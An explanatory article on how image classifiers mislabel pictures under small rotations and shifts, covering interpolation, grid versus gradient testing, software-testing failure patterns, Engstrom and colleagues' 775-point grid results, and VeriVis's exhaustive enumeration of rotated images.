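# Scattered misclassifications of image classifiers under small rotations and translations

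## Rotation and translation grids, and what scattered failures are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers fit a collection of pictures labelled by people, rather than by writing rules for telling a dog from a truck. Given a new picture, the network scores every label on the list and returns the one with the highest score.

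One way to test an image classifier is to rotate a picture by a few degrees, shift it by a few pixels, and check the predicted label again. A picture of a dog rotated by ten degrees still shows a dog, so the tester already knows the correct label. This works only for small changes, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Repeating the check at evenly spaced angles and shifts gives a grid of right and wrong answers for each picture.

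The wrong answers on such grids are often scattered. A classifier may label a picture correctly when it is rotated by 4 degrees, wrongly at 6, correctly at 8 and wrongly at 10. This matters when someone uses a limited number of tests to claim that a classifier copes with small rotations, because some common arguments for test coverage assume that neighbouring inputs produce similar results.

### Turning and shifting a picture

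Three numbers describe the change: the rotation angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. Together they are the transformation parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the picture about its centre and then add the shifts. A pixel at horizontal position u and vertical position v, both measured from the centre, moves to

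u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A rotation of 2 degrees with no shift leaves the centre of a picture fixed. In a picture 28 pixels wide, it moves a point at the right edge from (14, 0) to (13.99, 0.49), measured in pixels from the centre, which is a distance of about half a pixel. In a picture 299 pixels wide, it moves a point at the edge by about 5 pixels. A 2-degree step is therefore much coarser, in pixels, for a large picture than for a small one.

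The position (13.99, 0.49) falls between pixels, where a digital image has no values. Software usually handles this by applying the formula in reverse. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the corresponding position in the old image and computes a value from the nearby pixels, using a rule called interpolation. Nearest-pixel interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. If the position lies a fraction a of the way from left to right and b of the way from top to bottom, the weights are (1−a)(1−b) for the top-left pixel, a(1−b) for the top-right, (1−a)b for the bottom-left and ab for the bottom-right.

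The two rules can give very different pictures. Here is a row of four pixels with thin stripes, where 0 is black and 200 is a light grey, and where black enters from the left as the row moves right:

| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 200, 0, 200 |
| Half a pixel to the right, nearest-pixel | 0, 200, 0, 200 or 0, 0, 200, 0, depending on how the software breaks the tie |
| Half a pixel to the right, bilinear | 0, 100, 100, 100 |
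| One pixel to the right, either rule | 0, 0, 200, 0 |

Under the bilinear rule, the half-pixel shift erases the stripes as well as moving the row, while a whole-pixel shift leaves them at full contrast. Blur therefore does not increase steadily with the size of the shift, and a classifier that relies on fine texture could in principle be right with no shift, wrong at half a pixel and right again at one pixel. Under rotation, the fractions a and b vary across the image, so some parts blur more than others.

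Nearest-pixel interpolation avoids the blur but produces jagged edges. It also makes the image change in jumps. Over a small range of angles, every pixel keeps the same nearest neighbour and the output stays identical, until some pixel switches to a different neighbour. With bilinear interpolation, almost any change of angle slightly changes some pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which let them compute how the classifier's error changes with the rotation and translation parameters.

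Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves empty triangles in the frame, and shifting it leaves an empty band at the border. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a shift of three pixels right and three down leaves 183 of the 1,024 pixels empty, which the software has to fill. Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with black in their main experiments. They also tried mirror padding, which continues the picture by reflecting it at the border, and a "black canvas", which places the picture on a larger black background beforehand so that nothing leaves the frame.

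A classifier trained with one kind of padding was significantly less accurate when tested with the other. Training with both kinds, chosen at random for each picture, roughly matched the better of the two single-padding results. A wrong answer at 20 degrees may therefore be partly due to black corners that were absent from the training pictures, so the fill rule is part of the test. The black canvas addresses a different concern, that the rotation may have pushed the identifying part of the object out of view. Accuracy on the grid stayed low with the canvas too, so lost content cannot be the main explanation.

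### Failing points and two invented strips

A grid test runs the classifier on every combination of values from a fixed list for each parameter. Each combination is a grid point, and a failing point is one where the classifier gives a wrong label. The failure set of a picture contains all transformation parameters, tested or not, at which the classifier is wrong. The grid only samples this set, so the classifier's behaviour between neighbouring grid points remains unknown.

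The failure rate is the share of allowed transformations under which the classifier mislabels the image. The share of grid points that fail is an estimate of this rate. Software testers use the term the same way for ordinary programs. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) defines it as m/d, where d is the number of possible inputs and m is the number on which the program fails.

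A failure rate doesn't show where the failures occur. The two strips below are invented. Each shows the results for one picture at 31 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2, with no horizontal or vertical shift. A dot marks a correct label and an X a wrong one.

```
   -30            0            +30
A  ..................XXXXXXXXXX...
B  .X..XX...X.......XXX..X..X...X.
```

The failing points are contiguous in strip A, where they form one connected region, and scattered in strip B, where correct points lie between them. Three counts measure this difference. A run is an unbroken series of failing points, and a neighbour is the next grid point on either side.

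| | Strip A | Strip B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing points | 10 of 31 | 10 of 31 |
| Number of runs | 1 | 7 |
| Longest run | 10 points (6° to 24°) | 3 points (4° to 8°) |
| Failing points with no failing neighbour | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

If ten failing points were placed at random among 31 positions, they would form about 7.1 runs on average (10 × 22 / 31), and about half of them would have no failing neighbour. Strip B is about as scattered as that. Failures at every third angle would be more scattered, with ten runs of one point each.

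All three counts depend on the step size. At 1 degree instead of 2, some gaps in strip B might close and the single run in strip A might have holes. The counts also depend on the other parameters. On a grid with two shifts and an angle, each point away from the edges has six neighbours, one step up or down in each parameter. Failing points that look separate at zero shift may connect through points with a shift of one pixel, just as a straight cut across both arms of a letter U shows two separate pieces of a connected shape. Strip B therefore shows that failures are scattered along the angle, but not whether the full failure set is in one piece or many.

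### Two ways of choosing tests

Random testing, one of two old approaches to choosing test inputs, draws them at random from the input domain, the set of all possible inputs. It requires almost no knowledge of the program and allows statistical estimates of reliability. Chen, Tse and Yu recall that Thayer and colleagues recommended it in 1978 for the final stage of testing, while Myers, in a 1979 textbook, thought it "probably the poorest" method of designing test cases. Applied to a picture, it means drawing some angles and shifts at random and checking the labels. Each draw fails with probability 10/31 in both strip A and strip B, so the arrangement of failures makes no difference to plain random sampling. It does matter for adaptive random testing, a variant that spreads its tests out on the assumption that failures are contiguous.

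The other idea is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the tester expects to behave alike, and to run one or a few tests from each. If the members of each class either all pass or all fail, one test per class is enough. Boundary value analysis adds tests at and right next to the edges of the classes, where mistakes such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" show up. For rotations, a tester might form three classes (leaning left, nearly upright, leaning right), then test the middle of each and the angles around the boundaries between them. How well this works depends on how often the outcome changes and whether the tester can guess where. The outcome changes twice along strip A but 14 times along strip B, and nothing in the task description ("rotations up to 30 degrees") indicates where those 14 changes occur.

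### Blocks, strips and points

Chan, Chen, Mak and Yu (1996) noticed that the success of some class-based testing methods depends on both the number of failing inputs and the shape they form in the input domain. They sorted these shapes, called failure patterns, into three kinds. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) restate them in *Adaptive Random Testing* for a program with two numerical inputs. In a block pattern, the failing inputs are concentrated in one or a few regions. In a strip pattern, they form a narrow band. In a point pattern, they stand alone or form very small regions all over the domain. The strip pattern is unrelated to strips A and B above.

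Very small coding errors can produce each of these. For the strip, Chen, Leung and Mak describe a program whose inputs x and y both run from 0 to 10. The programmer wrote the condition x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4, so the program goes wrong exactly when the sum is above 3 and at most 4. Those inputs form a diagonal band across one corner of the square and cover 3.5% of its area.

*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of the other two patterns. In the block example, a program should output 2x when x and y both lie between 0 and 10 but outputs x instead, so all the failures lie in one square. In the point example, a program should add x and y but subtracts y from x when both are multiples of 4. It fails on roughly one in sixteen whole-number inputs, and each failure is surrounded by correct results.

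The three kinds are rough categories. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) counts a circle as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. In a single row of angles, a block and a strip can't be told apart, because either would appear as a run of failures. Strip A, with its one run, still differs from strip B, which looks much more like a point pattern.

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reports that Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points. But Chen and colleagues (2001) mention a trial of adaptive random testing on 12 published programs, and in three of them the failures followed the point pattern. The method gave no statistically significant advantage on those three.

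### Why testers expected failures to sit together

The expectation has an empirical basis, mostly in numerical programs. White and Cohen (1980) studied faults in the conditions that decide which branch of a program runs. A misplaced condition sends some inputs down the wrong branch, and these inputs lie between the boundary the programmer wrote and the correct one, as in the example with x + y. Ammann and Knight (1988) scanned the failure regions of some missile launch decision programs and found them locally continuous, but only "at the resolution used in scanning" (quoted in Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008, *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing*). That limit applies to any grid, including a grid of rotations.

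In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe a rule that testers drew from such findings. Inputs close to each other probably either all pass or all make the program fail, so a tester looking for failures should try inputs far from those that passed.

*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) is the most detailed of the early studies. It examines two Fortran programs from an experiment on software diversity. Both implemented a UK Atomic Energy Authority specification for a reactor trip function, the logic that decides from plant readings whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The programs had known faults, so Bishop could study how each one behaved.

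The first hint of contiguous failure regions came from the timing of failures. When inputs changed in small steps, as real plant readings tend to, the chance of failure fell the longer a program had run without one. It stayed constant when inputs were drawn at random from the full range. Contiguous regions would explain this difference, because stepwise inputs are still close to the failure region just after a program recovers and drift away from it over time.

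Bishop then adapted the test software to plot 15 two-dimensional slices of the input space around a detected failure. All 30 faults he analysed occupied contiguous regions. He called these regions "blobs", though he noted that many were angular and elongated. Several had edges along lines of constant reactor power, an intermediate value that the program computes from its inputs.

A slice can make failures look more common than they are. One fault caused failures in only about one in 10,000 executions on random inputs, but it filled some slices completely because it depended on just one or two inputs and the plot held those at their failing values. A strip of angles with both shifts fixed at zero is also a slice and can mislead in the same way.

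Bishop acknowledged that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones caught during development, so they were not typical of those that survive in software in use. He also noted that all his slices passed near a known failure, so they would have missed a separate region elsewhere. Later writers have sometimes dropped these reservations. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) describes faults as "proven" to occur in contiguous regions, but neither 30 faults in two programs nor the other studies of that period are enough to prove this.

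Bishop also had a theoretical argument, which is more useful here than the count of blobs because it helps predict when exceptions will occur. He treats a program as a chain of functions, each feeding the next. A fault in one function, such as a wrong table value or a misplaced boundary, typically spoils a continuous range of intermediate values. Tracing this range back through the earlier functions gives the inputs that fail. If an earlier function adds two inputs x and y, a single bad sum traces back to a line of inputs, and a range of bad sums to a solid diagonal band. Later functions may hide part of the error, for instance by clipping a value that is too large to the permitted maximum, and this cuts straight pieces off the region. Bishop expects the failing inputs to be contiguous as long as the functions before and after the fault are smooth and continuous.

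The exception occurs when an earlier function sends many inputs to the same value and has jumps, or when it rises and falls repeatedly. One continuous range of bad values can then come from several separate input regions, so a single fault produces many blobs. Bishop added that the shape of a failure region is harder to predict in more complex applications.

A neural network is a long chain of functions, and ordinary training does nothing to make its scores rise or fall steadily as a picture turns. The exception may therefore describe image classifiers better than the rule does. This inference comes from an argument about Fortran programs and would be weak without measurements, but results from Engstrom and colleagues agree with it. When they rotated pictures through 31 angles, the angles that caused misclassifications were not contiguous.

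## The 775-point grid on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the best-known grid experiment on image classifiers, Engstrom and colleagues found that the rotation angles that fool a network are not contiguous. They first posted the work in 2017 and revised it in 2019, and they tested networks from that period. Fawzi and Frossard had already observed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks, but they computed the smallest change that fools a network rather than testing a fixed grid.

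### The grid and the classifiers

The experiment used three standard collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, here 299 pixels wide. The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters at every position of the picture), adapted from a tutorial for the software library TensorFlow. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers were residual networks, or ResNets, a common choice at the time. The ImageNet classifier was the 50-layer ResNet-50.

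The grid combines 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 points per picture. The largest shift is about a tenth of the picture's width, and black fills the gaps at the border.

| | Width | Largest shift | Step between shifts | Step between angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 pixels | 3 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 2° |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 3 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 2° |
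| ImageNet | 299 pixels | 24 pixels | 12 pixels | 2° |

The grid is wide and fairly coarse. It includes rotations of 30 degrees, which make a photograph look plainly crooked, so the results don't describe a test limited to a few degrees of rotation. It also skips the 11 whole-pixel shifts between neighbouring ImageNet shifts.

The spacing concentrates the grid towards the edges of the allowed range, since 16 of the 25 pairs of shifts have at least one shift at its maximum. It also introduces blur on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. Sixteen of the 25 pairs include a half-pixel shift, which bilinear interpolation blurs even when the angle is zero. All the ImageNet shifts are whole pixels. Some of the misclassifications on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to blur as much as to movement.

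The default settings in MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the code for the experiment, cover 10,000 test images. Testing all 775 grid points on each image takes 7.75 million classifications.

### How many pictures fail somewhere

The table gives the accuracy of the standard models, meaning networks trained in the usual way for each dataset. The middle column shows accuracy after one transformation, drawn at random from the allowed ranges, is applied to each picture. The last column shows grid accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly at all 775 points.

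| | Unchanged pictures | One random transformation | Every grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

The grid includes the unchanged picture, so the last column also counts pictures that the classifier got wrong from the start as errors. On ImageNet, these make up 24% of all pictures. Of the pictures that the classifier initially got right, 26% on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet stay correct across the whole grid.

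Rotations and shifts also did damage separately, though less of it:

| Grid accuracy | 31 angles, no shift | 25 pairs of shifts, no rotation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.98% | 89.80% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.71% | 66.17% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 44.98% | 60.42% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, rotation alone fools the network on 29.0% of the digits and shifting alone on 10.2%. Together these account for at most 39.2% of the digits, yet 74.0% fail somewhere on the full grid. So at least 34.8% fail only when a rotation and a shift are combined, and testing angles alone would miss all of them. On CIFAR-10, at most 22% of pictures fail only under a combination, because rotation alone already fools the network on three-quarters of them.

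### The strips of fooling angles

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's results at the 31 angles for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, with one row per picture and errors in red. An appendix has the same kind of plot for 50 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The researchers describe the set of angles that fool the classifier as "nonconvex and not contiguous", and in the captions as "highly non-convex".

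A set is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its members. Along a single line of angles, a convex set is an unbroken interval, so "nonconvex" and "not contiguous" mean the same thing here: some correct angles lie between failing ones. Failing angles can fit this description and still be easy to find. Suppose a classifier is right from −20 to 20 degrees and wrong at every steeper angle on either side. Its failing angles form two runs with a gap between them, so they are nonconvex, but a tester could find them by trying the two extremes. Strip B in the previous section, with its seven runs, is a much harder case.

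The word "highly" and the choice to show the strips suggest that many rows look more like strip B. It is hard to say how many, because the paper includes no measure of how connected the failing points are, such as the number of runs or the share of failing points without a failing neighbour. It also has no two-dimensional map of failing points, which would show whether separate runs join up at other shifts. The team could have produced both from the 775 answers it already had for each picture, without running the classifier again.

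### How much of the grid fails for one picture

Cumulative plots in the paper show what percentage of the originally correct pictures fail at or above each share of the grid points. Engstrom and colleagues report that most pictures fail at only a small number of points, but a significant fraction fail at 20% or more, which is at least 155 of the 775. On MNIST that fraction is about 10%.

This description seems to fit MNIST better than the standard CIFAR-10 model. One random transformation produces errors on 39.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures that were wrong from the start can account for at most 7.4 points of that, so the originally correct ones must fail, on average, under at least 34% of random transformations. If more than half of them fail at hardly any points, the rest have to fail at well over half. The average also sets a floor: at least 18% of the originally correct CIFAR-10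 pictures fail under a fifth or more of the allowed transformations. (These averages come from uniform random draws. The grid leans towards large shifts, so its shares are probably somewhat higher.)

Shares of this size are possible without scattered failures. The three largest rotations in each direction, combined with all 25 pairs of shifts, make up 150 points, or 19% of the grid. A picture that failed at exactly those points would be close to the 20% mark.

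### Why gradient search misses failures that the grid finds

Most research on fooling classifiers uses gradient search rather than a grid. Engstrom and colleagues, who call this a first-order method, also ran a gradient search over the same range of rotations and shifts.

Gradient search needs a measure of how badly the classifier is doing. The measure used here, as is usual, is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01 the loss is 4.6. A loss below 0.69 (p above one half) guarantees a correct answer. With ten possible labels, a loss above 2.3 (p below one tenth) guarantees a wrong one, because some other label must then have a higher probability.

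The search starts at a random angle and shift, calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. The team allowed 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range, which is enough to cross the whole range in one direction. But the search stops at the first peak. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 0 degrees, 0.6 at 6 degrees, 0.2 at 10 degrees and 3.0 at 14 degrees. A search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 6 and stays there because the loss falls on both sides, yet the classifier is still right at 6 degrees. A grid with 2-degree steps also tests 14 degrees, where the classifier is wrong.

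The table compares four ways of choosing the transformation. Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Lower accuracy means the method found failures for more pictures.

| Accuracy of the standard model | One random draw | Gradient search, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
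| CIFAR-10 | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, a tester relying on gradients would report 62.69% accuracy, while the grid gives 2.80%. In the first two columns, 200 steps of gradient search did about as well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as one random draw with no search, so the steps seem to have gained almost nothing over the random starting point.

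To find out why, the team plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift, for one picture from each dataset in the main text and four in the appendix. The surfaces have many local maxima, most of them low. The MNIST surfaces have fewer, but their large flat regions leave the search without a direction to follow. Attacks that alter pixel values don't usually have this problem. Earlier work found that the different peaks in their loss surfaces have similar heights, so it hardly matters which one a search climbs. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters makes the peaks harder to escape. A rotation with two shifts has three parameters, compared with 3,072 adjustable values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

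A loss surface with many peaks is consistent with scattered failures, because separate regions of failure would normally produce separate peaks. But it doesn't show that failures are scattered, because a peak may stay below the level at which the label changes, like the one at 6 degrees in the example. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) similarly distinguishes between achieving the highest loss and achieving a wrong label. It plots the loss for three MNIST digits and replaces gradients with an evolution strategy, which draws batches of random candidates and moves towards the more successful ones, giving wrong labels more weight than high loss.

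The margin would have been a better quantity to plot. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) define it in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* as the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a plot of it would also show which transformations cause misclassification. They also abandoned gradients. Their method repeatedly divides the range of transformations into thirds and tests the centre of each piece, concentrating on the pieces most likely to contain a worse result.

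Others have confirmed the advantage of the grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), which uses essentially the same setup, reports that grid search found the most failures and that even 7,500 points lowered accuracy only slightly further. In partial contrast, *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the irregular surface is "largely alleviated" on CIFAR-10 when the search may also change individual pixel positions as well as rotate and shift the whole picture. This solves a different problem, because the extra freedom lets the search go around the low peaks but leaves the peaks along the angle and the two shifts unchanged.

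### Cropping and borders

Rotating and shifting push parts of a picture out of the frame, so perhaps the classifiers failed because the object was no longer fully visible. The black canvas was the test of this. On CIFAR-10, the code places the 32-pixel picture on a canvas 64 pixels wide, which leaves enough room for every rotation and shift on the grid. These are the grid accuracies with and without it:

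| | Original frame | Black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full grid | 2.80% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10, shifts only | 66.17% | 83.38% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations only | 24.71% | 12.44% |
| ImageNet, full grid | 31.42% | 15.38% |
| ImageNet, shifts only | 60.42% | 28.03% |
| ImageNet, rotations only | 44.98% | 23.81% |

If lost content were the cause, the right-hand column would be close to the accuracy on unchanged canvas pictures, which is 91.81% for CIFAR-10 and 73.60% for ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-10 shifts moved clearly in that direction, with the share of failing pictures falling from 34% to 17%. On ImageNet, results were worse with the canvas. The comparison is imperfect because the team trained new networks on the padded pictures, so the two columns differ in the network as well as the frame.

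With mirror padding, the standard CIFAR-10 network's grid accuracy was still only 5.37%. The same table lists 8.08% for black borders, while the main results list 2.80% for what looks like the same network and grid. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It's too small to change the conclusion that the network's grid accuracy is very low, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 2.80%.

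### What training and voting changed

An obvious remedy is to augment the training data by rotating and shifting each picture at random within the range of the grid. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes one form of augmentation, random crops, and without them the ImageNet grid accuracy drops from 31.42% to 16.52%.

Each time it uses a picture, worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of it, measures the loss on each and trains on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass (the calculation that adjusts the weights). Ordinary training requires one of each, so worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long.

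Voting uses the unmodified network to classify several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image's width, and returns the most common label.

| Grid accuracy | Standard | Augmentation | Worst-of-10 training | Worst-of-10 training with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.02% | 95.79% | 97.32% | 96.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.80% | 58.90% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
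| ImageNet | 31.42% | 32.90% | 52.76% | 56.45% |

Training on a wider range, up to 40 degrees, brought CIFAR-10 accuracy with voting to 81.52%. Training against small changes in pixel values, the standard defence against more familiar attacks, did not protect against rotations and translations. It left accuracy at 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and cut it to 1.20% on MNIST.

Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but helped little on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 75.96% to 65.96%. ImageNet accuracy under one random transformation rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, but about as many pictures as before still failed somewhere on the grid. Similarly, the augmented CIFAR-10 network was right on 90.92% of randomly transformed pictures and 90.02% of unchanged ones, yet 31% of all pictures were correct when unchanged and wrong somewhere on the grid. Most of those pictures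 probably have few failing points.

The voting results also give some indirect evidence about shape, which Engstrom and colleagues don't discuss. Voting should correct a failing point that is surrounded by correct ones. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting raised grid accuracy only to 7.85%, so 92% of pictures still had a grid point where the vote was wrong. Near such a point the correct label is usually not the most common one, which suggests that failures there are dense over a fair-sized neighbourhood, though there may be gaps. After worst-of-10 training on the wider range, voting raised grid accuracy from 71.15% to 81.52%, correcting about a third of the pictures that still failed. The failures left after that kind of training may be more isolated.

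This evidence is weak, though. Voting rotates a picture that the tester has already rotated, so the total rotation can reach 45 degrees, well outside the grid, and the picture is interpolated twice. With 775 separate votes per picture, a few will also be wrong by chance.

### Later models

Networks developed since 2019 are often less sensitive to small rotations and shifts. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on images that had been rotated, shifted and scaled in combination. The classifiers included vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and adding layers seemed to help more than making each layer wider. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured the worst-case accuracy of several vision transformers over small shifts. A version redesigned for stability under shifts consistently beat the others,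 so they still had room for improvement.

Increasing model size seems to be a less dependable remedy in vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found rotation the most disruptive of the changes it tested. For several of those changes, a model with 8 billion parameters switched its answers at least as often as one with 2 billion.

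In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted 560 pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of 4, moving the pixels pushed off one side to the other. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 8% of the shifts changed the answer, and 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that did so. On average, roughly 40% of the shifts changed the answer for an affected picture. A changed answer isn't always a wrong one, and they tried only two angles, −30 and 30 degrees, which is too few to show whether answers alternate as the angle changes.

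In one of their examples, the answer does alternate as the image shifts. Asked whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes, then no after a shift of two pixels to the left, and the answer kept changing at other small shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the model's probability made large jumps from one shift to the next, rather than wavering around one half.

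## VeriVis: testing every distinct image within two degrees of rotation

The grid of Engstrom and colleagues contains only three angles between −2 and 2 degrees, so it can't show what a classifier does at 0.7 degrees. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) closed such gaps for small rotations in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. Their tool, VeriVis, calculates every distinct image that rotating a photograph within the allowed range can produce, and runs the classifier on each one. For a photograph 299 pixels wide, that can mean 225,552 images instead of three.

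### Why one angle can stand for many

The infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees produce only finitely many distinct images, provided that the software uses nearest-pixel interpolation. Pei and colleagues split each transformation into a change in pixel positions and a change in pixel values. A brightness change adds the same number to every value without moving any pixels. Because values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, adding 3.2 gives the same image as adding 3.3. A rotation changes only the positions, which are also rounded to whole numbers.

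As the angle grows, the image changes only when a pixel crosses the midline between its row or column and the next, because rounding then moves it to a new position.

The allowed angles therefore fall into ranges, and testing one angle from each range is enough. Pei and colleagues call these angles critical parameter values. They define them as an increasing sequence c₁, c₂, …, cₙ such that, for any allowed value c between neighbours cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁, the transformed image is identical to the one at cᵢ or the one at cᵢ₊₁. To find them, VeriVis lists the midlines that each pixel can cross within the allowed range and calculates the angle of each crossing. It then combines the angles from all pixels and sorts them.

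All angles in one range produce the same image, so a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image gives the same answer at each of them. Testing all the critical values is therefore as good as testing every angle.

### The 3 by 3 image

Pei and colleagues illustrate the method with a nine-pixel image. The middle pixel is at (0, 0), the side pixels are at positions like (1, 0), and the corner pixels are at positions like (1, 1). The midlines run at ½ and 1½ pixels from the centre in each direction.

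Rotation by θ moves the side pixel (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). Its vertical coordinate reaches ½ at 30 degrees, where sin θ = ½, and its horizontal coordinate falls to ½ at 60 degrees, where cos θ = ½.

The corner pixel (1, 1) moves to (cos θ − sin θ, sin θ + cos θ). Its horizontal position equals √2 cos(θ + 45°), which falls to ½ when θ + 45° is about 69.3°, so θ is about 24.3°, and to −½ when θ + 45° is about 110.7°, so θ is about 65.7°. Its vertical position rises from 1 to 1.41 and returns to 1, so it never reaches the midline at 1½.

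The other side and corner pixels cross midlines at the same four angles, because a quarter turn maps the square onto itself. Between 0 and 90 degrees the picture therefore changes at about 24.3, 30, 60 and 65.7 degrees, which gives five ranges. With a letter for each pixel, an anticlockwise rotation produces these pictures:

| Angle | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | A B C | D E F | G H I |
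| 24.3° to 30° | B B F | D E F | D H H |
| 30° to 60° | B C F | A E I | D G H |
| 60° to 65.7° | B F F | B E H | D D H |
| 65.7° to 90° | C F I | B E H | A D G |

In the second and fourth pictures, the corners A, C, G and I are missing and each side pixel appears twice. The third picture has all nine pixels. A classifier that relied on a corner pixel could be right at 20 degrees, wrong at 27 and right again at 45. Losing a few pixels matters much less in a photograph, which has thousands, but the angle still determines which pixels disappear and which appear twice. Nearest-pixel interpolation therefore damages a picture unevenly as the angle grows, much as bilinear blur does.

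The formula that Pei and colleagues print for the critical angles contains an error. If a pixel moves from (i, j) to (i′, j′), the cosine of the angle is the dot product ii′ + jj′ divided by the product of the two points' distances from the centre. The paper has ij + i′j′ in place of the dot product. For the side pixel that moves from (1, 0) to (√3/2, ½), the correct formula gives 30 degrees and the printed one gives 64.3 degrees.

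Researchers in discrete geometry, the study of shapes made of whole-number points, had already described these angles exactly. Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call them hinge angles. An angle α is a hinge angle if there are whole numbers p, q and k for which

2q cos α + 2p sin α = 2k + 1

Setting p = 1, q = 0 and k = 0 gives sin α = ½, so α is 30 degrees. Setting p = −1, q = 1 and k = 0 gives cos α − sin α = ½, so α is about 24.3 degrees.

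Nouvel and Rémila also point out that the picture at a hinge angle can differ from the pictures on both sides of it. At exactly 30 degrees, all four side pixels sit on a midline. If the software rounds halves upwards, ½ becomes 1 but −½ becomes 0, so two of the four pixels move and two don't. A careful tester would therefore take an angle from inside each range rather than from its edge, although the difference is only a few pixels.

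### How many angles within two degrees

Pei and colleagues allowed rotations from −2 to 2 degrees and shifts from −10 to 10 pixels. They list the maximum number of critical values for several image sizes:

| Image width | Rotation within 2° | Shifts within 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 8,370 | 400 |
| 224 pixels | 95,496 | 400 |
| 299 pixels | 225,552 | 400 |

The number of shifts doesn't depend on the image size, because only whole-pixel shifts produce new images. Counting both ends of the range would give 21 × 21 = 441 shifts, so the figure of 400 seems to leave out one end on each axis.

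The paper's introduction gives the figure 95,496 for a 299-pixel image, which contradicts the table. Another version of *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives the same counts by size, but its introduction does not have that sentence.

A rough calculation supports the table. Under a small rotation, a pixel at height v above the centre moves sideways by about v times the angle in radians, and it crosses about one midline for every pixel width it travels. In a picture N pixels wide, the average height above or below the centre is N/4. Over the full span of 4 degrees, or 0.0698 radians, the average pixel crosses about 0.0698 × N/4 midlines sideways and as many vertically, so all N² pixels make about 0.0349 × N³ crossings. Four pixels cross at each critical angle, as in the small example, so there are about 0.0087 × N³ different angles. That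 is about 98,000 for 224 pixels and 233,000 for 299, within 4% of the table's figures. The agreement suggests that the error in the printed formula did not affect the counts.

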